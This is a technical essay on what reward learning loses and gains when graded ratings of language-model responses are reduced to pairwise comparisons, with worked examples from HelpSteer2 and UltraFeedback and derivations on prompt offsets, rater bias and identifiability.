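# What is lost and gained when ratings are converted into comparisons for reward learning

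## How ratings become comparisons

Developers routinely convert ratings into comparisons when preparing data to improve language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. People or AI judges read a model's answers and score them, say from 0 to 4. The developers then take two answers to the same question, record which one scored higher, and discard the scores. This takes a few lines of code, but it removes information about quality, since an excellent answer gets the same label as a poor one that was paired with something worse.

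A *prompt* is the text a user sends to the model, which may be a question, an instruction, or a whole conversation so far. A *response* is what the model writes back. A *rating* is a score that a rater gives to one response on a fixed scale. A *comparison* records which of two responses is better, but not how good either of them is.

Developers can't hire enough people to read every response a model writes during training, so they train a second model to stand in for the raters. This *reward model* takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y), where higher is supposed to mean better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which a small layer attached to an existing language model turns its internal state at the end of the response into one score. The training data determines what that score means beyond "higher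 is better".

### Two losses

Training a reward model means minimising a *loss*, a number that grows as the model's scores fit the data worse. If the developers have ratings, they can ask the model to predict the rating itself. With h for the rating, the squared-error loss on one response is

(r(x, y) − h)²

A *regression reward model* is trained to predict ratings by minimizing squared error, so its output is on the raters' scale. If a response is rated 4, predicting 3 gives a loss of 1 and predicting 1 gives a loss of 9. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained reward models this way at NVIDIA, on scores from 0 to 4. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) used a variant that rescaled 1-to-7 ratings to the range 0 to 1 and restricted the model's output to the same range.

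Comparisons offer no number to predict. The standard way round this is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every response has a hidden score and that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. By convention the preferred response in a pair is "chosen" and the other "rejected", and the loss on the pair is

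−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, and 0.05 when it leads by 3. It depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It concludes that a reward model trained on comparisons is a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device", and warns against treating its raw score as an absolute utility.

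### The conversion

A developer who has ratings but wants to use the Bradley–Terry loss must first convert them into comparisons. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, the developer subtracts one rating from the other and keeps only the sign of the result. The higher-rated response becomes "chosen" and the lower-rated one "rejected". If the ratings are equal, the pair is usually discarded. Bansal and colleagues explain that the pairwise loss needs a winner, so a model cannot learn from a pair marked "equal".

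Suppose there are three prompts with two responses each, all rated from 0 to 4.

| Prompt | Ratings | Difference | Record after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 3 | 1 | first chosen, second rejected |
| B | 1 and 0 | 1 | first chosen, second rejected |
| C | 2 and 2 | 0 | none |

Prompts A and B now have identical records, even though A had two good responses and B had two bad ones. On the scale that Wang and colleagues gave their raters, A's responses were "extremely helpful" (4) and "mostly helpful" (3), while B's were "borderline unhelpful" (1) and no use at all (0). In the converted data, the response rated 1 is labeled "chosen" and the response rated 3 is labeled "rejected".

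Prompt C produces no comparison because its two responses are tied. Their ratings showed that both were better than every response to B and worse than every response to A, but this information is lost when only responses to the same prompt are compared. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, a protocol for testing how well reward models select data, point out that responses tied within one prompt can still differ in quality from responses to other prompts.

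The guidelines for HelpSteer2's raters contain a real version of prompt A. The user supplies a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. The response "No" earns a 4, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" earns a 3, presumably because the user asked for one word. Another example asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. A long and mostly sensible list earns a 3, and a response that blames the reader's tainted soul and recommends spiritual guidance earns a 1. Converting these ratings into comparisons makes the 3 "rejected" in the pop song example and "chosen" in the eczema example. The response recommending spiritual guidance would also be "chosen" if it were paired with a response rated 0.

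Lambert likewise observes that the chosen answer in preference data in general is often incorrect and only better than the alternatives shown. He adds that models can still learn from pairs in which every answer is wrong. That seems right as far as order is concerned. A model can learn from the record for prompt B that one bad response is better than another, but not that both were bad.

### Two datasets that went through it

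According to Lambert, when raters score responses, the most common practice is to reduce the scores to chosen and rejected responses. Two widely used public datasets show how this is done.

HelpSteer2 has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three raters scored every response, and two more were added when the scores differed widely. Raters scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, because early analysis suggested that this made the scores better calibrated. Quality control removed about half of all annotations. Wang and colleagues trained their reward model on the ratings themselves, but converted them into comparisons for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model directly on comparisons. They treated the response with the higher helpfulness score as the chosen one and discarded pairs with identical scores. The training set's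 roughly 10,150 prompts yielded 7,221 pairs, so ties removed nearly three in ten.

The raters had also stated directly which response they preferred, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) later published these preferences. In 45.5% of pairs with tied helpfulness scores, the raters still showed a consistent preference for one response. On a five-point scale, two responses can both deserve a 3 even though one is visibly better. This information was lost when the responses were rated, so no method of converting the scores could have recovered it.

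The other dataset, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), uses an AI judge. It contains 63,967 prompts, each with four responses drawn from a pool of 17 models. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Cui and colleagues showed it all four responses to a prompt at once to keep its scoring consistent. To train a reward model, they averaged each response's four scores and paired responses to the same prompt, which gave 340,025 comparisons. Four responses make six pairs, so there could have been 383,802 comparisons, and ties presumably account for most of the missing 11%.

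In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used UltraFeedback to train a small chat model. For each prompt, they kept only one pair, made up of the response with the highest average rating and one of the other three chosen at random. They used a random response rather than the lowest-rated one because it added diversity and made the training task harder. The two responses' average ratings might therefore differ by a quarter of a point or by nearly the whole scale, and the pair does not record the difference.

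### Keeping the gap

Developers can also keep the size of the difference, as a *margin* m inside the loss:

−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) − m)

The margin m is the difference between the two ratings, so in Lambert's example, ratings of 5 and 2 give m = 3. With a margin, the chosen response's score must exceed the rejected one's by more before the loss becomes small. When m = 1, a score lead of 1 gives a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.31 without the margin. Meta introduced this method for its Llama 2 models. Cui and colleagues adopted it for UltraFeedback, where they rescaled the rating differences to between 0 and 1 because they were combining several datasets with different scales. The margin has not become standard, and Lambert reports that Meta removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

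However, a margin does not distinguish prompt A from prompt B, because both have a gap of 1 and so get the same label and the same margin. The developer can recover how far apart the responses were, but not how good they were.

### Whether the steps are equal

A fair objection is that the ratings may never have held as much information as they appear to. Economists distinguish ordinal utility, where only the ranking counts, from cardinal utility, where the size of the differences also counts. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) apply this distinction to ratings of machine-written text and classify the usual five-point scale as ordinal. Treating its steps as equal assumes that the rater perceived them as equal, which they call "impossible to verify". They cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers using such scales made this assumption, but only one of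 them justified it.

On the HelpSteer2 scale, going from 0 to 1 takes a response from useless to slightly useful, while going from 3 to 4 removes some remaining room for improvement. A rater could easily think the lower step is much bigger. Suppose the true values of the five points are 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Every comparison stays the same because the order has not changed. But the gap is now 1 under prompt A and 5 under prompt B, so a margin of 1 for both was wrong, and so were the targets for the squared-error loss.

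Comparing the levels of ratings across prompts depends less on the numbers assigned to the scale than comparing the gaps between them does. With the new values, the worse response to A is rated 8 and the better response to B is rated 5, so the response to A still rates higher. Any relabelling that preserves the order gives the same result. To conclude that a 3 on one prompt is better than a 1 on another, we need to assume that the rater applied the written descriptions in the same way to both prompts, but not that the steps between ratings are equal. In this weaker sense, ratings contain absolute information, and converting them into comparisons discards it.

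Consistent use of the descriptions is also an assumption, especially across raters. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a scale from 0 to 100 on which one rater stays between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100, so their scores are not comparable even though they share a scale. They suggest showing raters a best and a worst possible answer so that everyone's scale has the same ends. This may work for translation, where there are few correct answers, but not for open-ended tasks such as storytelling. Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt is a simpler way to remove a constant difference in severity, as long as the same rater scored both.

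Comparisons still depend partly on the assumption of equal steps between ratings if somebody averaged the scores first, as Cui and colleagues did. For example, a response with aspect scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2 averages 4.25, so it beats a response with four 4s, which averages 4. If a 2 is so bad that it should count as 0, the first average falls to 3.75 and the second response wins. The final record keeps only the order of the responses, so it doesn't show that the order depended on the assumed distances between scores.

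### What developers do with the scores

How much this matters depends on how the reward model is used. It matters least in *best-of-n*, which generates n responses to one prompt, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. Cui and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues both used their reward models this way. Only the order of the scores within a prompt affects which response is returned. For prompt B, best-of-n returns the response rated 1, which is the better of the two but still poor.

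In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Wang and colleagues did this on HelpSteer2's prompts with a common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They first standardised the rewards by subtracting the average reward over the dataset's responses and dividing by the standard deviation. Because they used the same average and standard deviation for every prompt, any difference in reward level between prompts remained during training.

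Developers also use reward models to filter data, for instance by keeping the top 30% of a large pool of responses to many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that this *pooled selection* needs scores that are comparable between prompts, unlike picking the best response to a single prompt. If a developer wants to keep two of the six responses to A, B and C, the two with the highest ratings are both from A and average 3.5. With the converted records, the obvious rule is to keep whatever is "chosen", which gives a 4 and a 1, with an average of 2.5. A reward model trained on the comparisons would still score all six, and it might happen to score the responses to A above those to B, but doing so would not lower its training loss.

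The most demanding use is accepting or refusing a single response. A company might want its chatbot to show an answer only if it deserves at least a 2, and otherwise to try again or hand over to a person. By the ratings, both responses to A and both responses to C pass, while both responses to B fail. A comparison needs a second response, and even if the company generates one, the first could beat it without being good enough to show.

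## What the mathematics says is lost

Conversion loses information in two steps. If a prompt has two responses rated h₁ and h₂, the average and difference of the ratings together hold the same information as the ratings themselves. Subtracting one rating from the other keeps the difference, or *gap*, but loses the average, which is the *level* of quality at that prompt. Keeping only the sign of the gap then loses its size.

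Prompt A, with ratings of 4 and 3, has the same gap as prompt B, with ratings of 1 and 0, but a higher level. A prompt with ratings of 4 and 0 has the same level as prompt C, with ratings of 2 and 2, but a much larger gap. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) uses a separate statistical model for each of three kinds of data: a noisy score for one item, a noisy difference between two items, and the sign of a noisy difference. Level and gap size matter for different decisions.

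### The offset that comparisons leave free

Take any reward model r(x, y) and add an amount c(x) that may vary from prompt to prompt but is the same for every response to one prompt. This amount is a *prompt offset*, and the new score is r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For any two responses to prompt x,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the scores only through this difference, so it is the same for r and r′. The sign of the difference is also the same, so r and r′ rank each prompt's responses in the same order. Both results still hold if a margin is added to the loss.

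*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, c(x). Comparisons can't distinguish equivalent functions, an ambiguity the paper describes as well known in this family of preference models. The ambiguity is large because every prompt has its own c(x). HelpSteer2's 7,221 converted pairs each come from a different prompt, so they leave 7,221 values of c(x) undetermined.

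The usual tests can't detect an offset either. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that benchmarks such as RewardBench check whether a reward model correctly orders responses to the same prompt. Two reward models could have identical accuracy on such a benchmark and still assign completely different levels of reward.

A trained model's offsets needn't be random, because a neural network scores all prompts with the same parameters. But only an audit of the trained model can show how closely the offsets track quality.

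### Why ratings fix the offset

The squared-error loss on ratings does depend on c(x). Suppose a prompt has n responses, with scores rⱼ and ratings hⱼ. Write eⱼ = rⱼ − hⱼ for the error on response j, and ē for the average error. Then

(1/n) Σ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σ (eⱼ − ē)² + ē²

To see why, write each eⱼ as (eⱼ − ē) + ē and square it. The cross terms add up to 2ē Σ(eⱼ − ē), which is zero because deviations from an average always sum to zero. The average error is also the mean score minus the mean rating, so

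regression loss = (1/n) Σ (eⱼ − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use this split to study what each part contributes to training. The part containing the sum of (eⱼ − ē)² is a within-prompt term. An offset shifts every eⱼ and ē by the same amount, so it doesn't change this term. For two responses, the term equals a quarter of the squared difference between the score gap and the rating gap.

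Adding the offset changes the other term to (r̄ + c(x) − h̄)². This is smallest when c(x) = h̄ − r̄, which makes the mean score equal the mean rating. Regression therefore has exactly one best offset for each training prompt, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss is the same for every offset.

The level the loss fixes is only as accurate as the ratings. If one severe rater scored every response to a prompt, h̄ includes that severity, and the loss trains the model to reproduce it.

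### Comparisons that never connect two prompts

If teams from two football leagues never play each other, match results can rank the teams within each league, but extra matches within the leagues will never show which league is stronger.

Shah and colleagues describe this with a *comparison graph*, in which each item is a point and a line joins any two items that somebody compared. The items' quality scores are identifiable only if the graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines links every pair of items. In reward modelling an item is a response to a particular prompt, and conversion draws lines only between responses to the same prompt. HelpSteer2's converted data therefore form 7,221 separate pieces of two points each. UltraFeedback has up to 63,967 pieces, with at most four points in each. All the scores in one piece can be raised or lowered by the same amount without affecting the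 other pieces.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't solve this. Shah and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared error of the estimated scores that is proportional to d/(λ₂n), where d is the number of items and n is the number of comparisons. λ₂ measures how well connected the graph is. It is zero when the graph is in separate pieces, so the bound is infinite however large n is.

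For connected graphs, however, they prove that the error from comparisons shrinks at the same rate as the error from numeric scores, apart from constant factors. So the level is lost because developers compare only responses to the same prompt, not because they use comparisons. A single comparison between a response to prompt A and a response to prompt B would connect the two prompts, and some annotation schemes do collect such comparisons.

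### Adding 5 to one prompt

Suppose a reward model reproduces the ratings of the three example prompts perfectly, and somebody then adds 5 to its scores for prompt B.

| Prompt | Ratings | Original scores | Scores after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 3 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 3 |
| B | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 6 and 5 |
| C | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |

The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.31 on both A's pair and B's pair, before and after. Prompt C contributes no pair because it has a tie. The regression loss on prompt B rises from 0 to 25, entirely in the term for the means.

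Suppose a developer keeps the two highest-scoring of the six responses. With the original scores, these are the two responses to A, whose ratings average 3.5. After the change, they are the two responses to B, whose ratings average 0.5. Picking two responses at random would give an average rating of 2, so filtering by the changed scores is much worse than not filtering at all.

A smaller offset does less damage. Adding 2.5 to B's scores gives 3.5 and 2.5, so the kept responses are A's better response and B's better response, with an average rating of 2.5. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's formula, the change in average quality equals the fraction of the kept set that was replaced, times the difference in average rating between the added and removed responses. Here half of the set was replaced, and a response rated 1 took the place of one rated 3, so the average fell by 1.

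The offset changed how many of the two places went to responses to prompt B, but it couldn't change which of those responses would get a place first.

### Which decisions an offset can change

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats data as sufficient for a task if all the reward functions that fit the data equally well lead to the same result in that task. When the data are comparisons between responses to the same prompt, r and r + c(x) always fit equally well. Losing the level therefore leaves a decision unaffected only if no choice of c(x) can change that decision.

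The offsets don't affect best-of-n, because it depends only on the order of responses to one prompt. They also don't affect a comparison of two language models by their mean scores on the same prompts, because they add the average of c(x) to both means and leave the difference unchanged. If the two models answered different prompts, however, the offsets wouldn't cancel, and the model whose prompts had larger offsets could win.

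Reinforcement learning needs a short derivation. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the language model gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) for the same probability in the *reference model*, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The standard objective for a prompt is

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y | x) log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where both sums run over all responses y. The first sum is the expected score. The second is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. Now define

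π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Putting this into the objective cancels the reference model, and what remains is

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β Σ π(y | x) log[π(y | x) / π*(y | x)]

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so π* is the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

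Adding an offset c(x) to the reward multiplies both exp(r(x, y)/β) and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so π* doesn't change. For example, if β is 1 and the reference model gives each of B's two responses half of the time, scores of 1 and 0 lead to probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 6 and 5.

The result holds even if a real network can't adjust its behaviour separately for each prompt. Whatever responses a network produces, the offsets add the average of c(x) over the training prompts to its total objective, so they can't change which of two networks scores higher.

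Adding a constant to every score for a prompt can make the optimum harder to reach. Training algorithms generate a sample of responses and raise the probability of each roughly in proportion to its score. If a prompt's two responses score 6 and 5, sampling either one strongly raises its probability, even if it is the worse response. The constant's effect cancels on average, but it adds a lot of noise in a small sample. *Direct Preference Optimization* warns that without some normalisation for each prompt, the updates could have high variance and training could become unstable. It lists two common remedies, which are training a second network to predict the typical score at each prompt and subtracting the score of a human-written answer to the same prompt.

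The table below also shows what happens if the gaps inside prompts change size while the order stays the same.

| Decision | Can an offset change it? | Can gap sizes change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n for one prompt | No | No |
| Optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning | No | Yes |
| Comparing two models' mean scores on the same prompts | No | Yes |
| Pooled selection across prompts | Yes | Yes |
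| Accepting responses above a fixed score | Yes | Yes |
| Declining to answer when even the best response scores too low | Yes | Yes |

A single Bradley–Terry score has no probabilistic meaning of its own, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step that turns reward scores into probabilities for uses such as fixed thresholds. Its two examples are routing, where the score helps decide which model should handle a request, and safety gating.

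The calibration step has to take the prompt into account, though. A curve that always converts higher scores into higher probabilities preserves the order of the whole pool. After 5 is added to every score for prompt B, B's useless response scores 5 and A's excellent one scores 4, and no such curve can put them back in the right order. The developer would need some information about the offset at each prompt, which within-prompt comparisons don't provide.

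In practice, a threshold chosen on one dataset can keep a very different share of responses on another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose thresholds for six released reward models so that each kept 30% of the responses to half of the prompts in HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. On the other half, the same thresholds kept 26% to 35%. On HelpSteer2, five of the six kept between 46% and 60%. The cause may be that HelpSteer2's responses are better, rather than offsets. Either way, a developer who reused one of those five thresholds would have kept far more than the intended 30%.

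### When prompts compete

Best-of-n is the only decision in the table that isn't affected by either kind of loss. Training a language model depends on the gaps but not on the level. With β at 1 and two responses that were equally likely before training, the trained model gives the better one 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 98% of the time if the gap is 4.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove an impossibility theorem for training algorithms that receive only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. No such algorithm can guarantee to pick the model the developer likes best from every possible set of feasible language models, for every possible developer. The theorem assumes that the developer has consistent preferences over whole models. Under standard axioms from economics, this means that a model's value is the sum over prompts of the expected value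 of its responses.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, Model 2 gives the better answer to a request for a film review, and the models are otherwise identical. Two developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better but disagree on how much better it is. The first values the better and worse medical answers at 4 and 0, and the better and worse reviews at 4 and 3. The second values the medical answers at 4 and 3, and the reviews at 4 and 0.

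| | Value of Model 1 | Value of Model 2 | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 4 = 4 | Model 1 |
| Second developer | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 4 = 7 | Model 2 |

Both developers record the same two comparisons. An algorithm given the same data must return the same model, so one developer gets the wrong model. Repeating the comparisons adds no information because the answers would be the same each time.

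The missing information here is the size of the gaps. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that two reward functions rank all possible models identically exactly when

r⁽¹⁾(x, y) = a · r⁽²⁾(x, y) + b(x)

for some positive number a that is the same for all prompts. The term b(x) is a prompt offset. So a developer who wants to rank language models needs to know how the gaps at different prompts compare in size, but never needs the levels.

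The theorem matters only if prompts compete. If one feasible model gives the best available response to every prompt, comparisons are enough to find it. In practice, prompts share a network with limited capacity, and the KL penalty works like a shared budget for moving away from the reference model. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that the loss ended higher than it began on 27 of them, even though the average loss fell. This is decent evidence of trade-offs, although some of those examples may have had labels that a better model would disagree with.

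It is also a worst-case result, which proves that some developers will get the wrong model but doesn't estimate how many. In a small test on pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, Whitfill and Slocum found that DPO with ordinary comparisons still favoured their labelers' preferred model 83% of the time.

Ratings have the same problem unless a one-point gap is worth the same amount at every prompt. A rater who scores helpfulness from 0 to 4 has probably not considered whether a point on a medical question is worth as much as a point on a film review. Partly for this reason, Whitfill and Slocum reject ordinary rating scales and propose asking raters how much they would pay for the better response.

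### Whether choice frequencies reveal the gaps

Defenders of comparisons have a good reply, which is that people aren't perfectly consistent. If a response is only slightly better, some people will choose the other one, and the share who do so indicates how close the two are. Under the Bradley–Terry model the relation is exact. With P for the probability of choosing y₁ over y₂,

log[P / (1 − P)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

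as *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes in its analysis of preference learning.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves a version of this for comparisons between sequences of actions. Comparisons with this kind of noise contain more information than perfect ones, which reveal only the order. The impossibility theorem still holds because it assumes that every comparison matches the developer's true preference. If the two developers above chose with Bradley–Terry noise, the first would pick the better medical answer 98% of the time and the second only 73%, so their data would differ. The proof requires noise of exactly this form and unlimited data in which each pair comes up repeatedly. According to the paper, many other kinds of noise would not reveal the gaps.

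This argument applies especially poorly to converted ratings. The higher-rated item is certain to win whether the two ratings are 4 and 0 or 4 and 3. The only remaining noise comes from the ratings themselves, and averaging several raters' scores removes much of it.

*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) illustrates what goes wrong with noise-free comparisons. An agent has to cross a grid while avoiding orange squares and red squares, where red is only slightly worse than orange. An expert compares three routes, one good, one orange and one red, and gives all three comparisons correctly. Let a be the score gap between the good route and the orange one, and b the gap between orange and red. If each route has its own score, the Bradley–Terry loss is

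−log σ(a) − log σ(b) − log σ(a + b)

The expert meant a to be large and b small, but swapping them gives the same loss, so the data provide no reason to prefer that assignment. The loss also keeps falling as both gaps grow, so their final size depends on when training stops or on what else limits the scores. The paper concludes that the Bradley–Terry model suits preferences of similar significance.

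Whitfill and Slocum raise two objections to inferring gaps from frequencies, even when people make the comparisons directly. One is that real datasets usually contain a single label for each pair, so there is no way to tell how often people would make the same choice.

This is correct for a single pair, but a reward model learns from many similar pairs at once. If concise answers beat wordy ones in 60% of a thousand comparisons, the model can learn a small score gap between them without seeing any pair twice. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give this some theoretical support. They prove that, given enough data, Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true frequencies, and matches those frequencies exactly if any set of scores can.

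Their results also contain a warning, because the frequencies depend on how the developers put the pairs together. Suppose that for each prompt the winner comes from one pool of responses and the loser, independently, from another. Write p₊(y | x) and p₋(y | x) for the probability of drawing y from each pool. Pukdee and colleagues show that the matching score is then

r(x, y) = log[p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]

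up to the usual offset. A response that is three times as common among winners as among losers gets a score of log 3, or about 1.1, whether it is slightly better than the alternatives or vastly better. Developers create data like this whenever they take all the winners from a strong model and all the losers from a weak one. The gaps then describe how the responses differ in origin, and may say little about how much anyone would care.

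The other objection is harder to answer. Whitfill and Slocum compare two pairs of responses. In the first, the responses differ only in an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign both pairs about the same gap in reward.

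More labels would hardly help, even if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right. People would choose the worse response about once in 149 comparisons with a gap of 5, and about once in 22,000 with a gap of 10. Telling these gaps apart would take thousands of labels for each kind of pair, and a few careless clicks would ruin the estimate. In Shah and colleagues' theory, the worst-case error likewise grows without limit unless they cap the size of the scores.

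On the HelpSteer2 scale, a rater can express the difference by giving the misspelled answer a 3 and the dangerous one a 0. If the better response in each pair gets a 4, conversion records both pairs identically, as a win for the better response.

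## What the mathematics says is gained

Some raters are more lenient than others, so a developer who pools their ratings can mistake a rater's leniency for the quality of a response. Converting ratings into comparisons can remove this error.

### Cancelling the rater

The simplest model splits a rating into three parts:

h = q + b + ε

Here q is the quality of the response and b is the *rater offset*, the amount by which this rater scores everything higher or lower than others do. The rest, ε, is noise, which includes careless mistakes and the rater's personal taste for this particular response. If one rater scores two responses, the difference between the ratings is

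h₁ − h₂ = (q₁ + b + ε₁) − (q₂ + b + ε₂) = q₁ − q₂ + ε₁ − ε₂

and the offset is gone. Suppose a severe rater who takes 2 points off everything scores prompt A, whose responses deserve 4 and 3, and a lenient rater who adds 2 points scores prompt B, whose responses deserve 1 and 0. The ratings are 2 and 1 for A, and 3 and 2 for B. Anyone who trusts them will conclude that B has the better responses, but the comparisons are still correct.

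When one rater scores every response to a prompt, that rater's leniency shifts all the scores by the same amount. Subtracting one score from another removes this shift, but it necessarily also removes information about how good the responses are overall.

If different raters scored the two responses, the difference between their ratings still includes b₁ − b₂. For example, if the severe rater scores A's better response and a neutral rater scores the worse one, the ratings are 2 and 3, and the conversion records the worse response as the winner.

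The size of offsets in practice matters a lot, and some of the best evidence on it comes from academic peer review. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) fitted this model to about 6,000 scores, given on a ten-point scale, from NeurIPS 2014, a machine-learning conference they had chaired. The variance was 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for reviewer offsets and 1.27 for the remainder, which they interpret as each reviewer's subjective opinion. Offsets therefore made up only about 9% of the total variance, and subtraction would leave the much larger subjective part in place.

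Subtracting one rating from another also increases the noise. If each rating has noise variance V_ε, the difference has noise variance 2V_ε. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the quality of one response and can have the same rater score a reference response of known quality. Using the first rating alone gives an error variance of V_b + V_ε, where V_b is the variance of the raters' offsets. Subtracting the reference's rating changes this to 2V_ε, which is an improvement only if V_b is larger than V_ε. At NeurIPS, V_b was much smaller.

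The gain in the accuracy of comparisons can also be small. With the NeurIPS variances and normally distributed errors, if two papers differ in quality by one standard deviation, their scores put them in the wrong order 24% of the time when the same reviewer scores both, and 26% when a different reviewer scores each.

Offsets may be larger for other kinds of judgment. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) fitted the same model to ratings of reviews. The offset variance was about 0.45 of the quality variance for most types of evaluator and 0.78 for evaluators whose own papers had been reviewed, compared with 0.19 at NeurIPS. If the ratio were 0.78 and the other NeurIPS figures were unchanged, two different raters would get the order wrong 30% of the time.

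### Raters who stretch the scale

Raters may also differ in how they space out their scores. Suppose a rater gives an item of quality q the score f(q), where f is any strictly increasing function. Then f(q₁) > f(q₂) exactly when q₁ > q₂, so the difference between the two scores always has the right sign. A rater offset b is the special case f(q) = q + b.

The way a rater uses the scale can still distort the size of the gap, as with the unequal steps on the HelpSteer2 scale. If a rater who is reluctant to give high scores reports q²/4, the gaps at prompts A and B, which should both be 1, become 1.75 and 0.25. If a developer used the gaps as margins in the loss, this rater would distort the margins, although lenient raters would not.

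Real scales also limit the protection that signs provide. If this rater has to give whole numbers, B's scores of 0.25 and 0 both become 0, and the pair is lost as a tie. A lenient rater who gives 4 to everything decent creates similar ties at the top of the scale.

The result can also depend on whether the developer averages scores across raters before converting them into comparisons. Suppose two raters give a pair of responses 3 and 2, and a third gives them 0 and 4. Two of the three prefer the first response, but the second has the higher average, 2.67 against 2. Averaging first gives extra weight to a rater who uses the whole scale. To prevent this, the developer has to convert each rater's scores separately and then count votes. Wang and colleagues' conversion of HelpSteer2 used scores already averaged over raters, so it would cancel offsets between raters but not differences in how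 they space their scores.

### How reliable a prompt's average rating is

Conversion throws away each prompt's average rating, which is a real loss only if the average was informative. Suppose m raters each score all n responses to a prompt. Their average rating equals the true average quality of those responses plus an error. The offsets contribute V_b/m to the variance of this error, and the noise contributes V_ε/(mn). Writing s² = V_b + V_ε/n for the error variance with one rater, the total is s²/m. If τ² is the variance of true average quality from prompt to prompt, then

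reliability = τ² / (τ² + s²/m)

This is the fraction of the variation in average ratings that comes from quality. Only adding raters reduces both the noise and the offsets. Adding responses per prompt reduces the noise but not the offsets, because the same raters score every response.

A developer who uses the average rating without adjusting it has an expected squared error of s²/m, while one who ignores it and treats every prompt as equally good has an expected squared error of τ². Using the average therefore gives a smaller error when τ² is greater than s²/m, that is, when reliability is above one half.

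A compromise is to multiply each prompt's deviation from the overall average by a weight w. Taking the ratings at face value corresponds to w = 1, and converting them into comparisons corresponds to w = 0. The expected squared error is (1 − w)²τ² + w²s²/m, and the w that minimizes it equals the reliability. The table assumes two responses per prompt, an offset variance of 0.25 and a noise variance of 0.5, so s² is 0.5.

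| τ² | Raters | Reliability | Error at face value | Error if ignored | Error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 75% | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 38% | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 67% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

With three raters, the average is worth keeping at face value if prompts differ a lot in quality. If they differ little, it is worth discarding, although ten raters would be enough to make it worth keeping. The weighted average is best in every row, but the developer has to estimate the variances to use it.

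For pooled selection, the prompt averages are worth keeping at somewhat lower reliability. Suppose quality varies as much within prompts as between them, the errors are normally distributed, and the offsets are the only noise in the ratings. Scores with and without the averages then select equally good responses at a reliability of one third, and scores with the averages select better ones above that.

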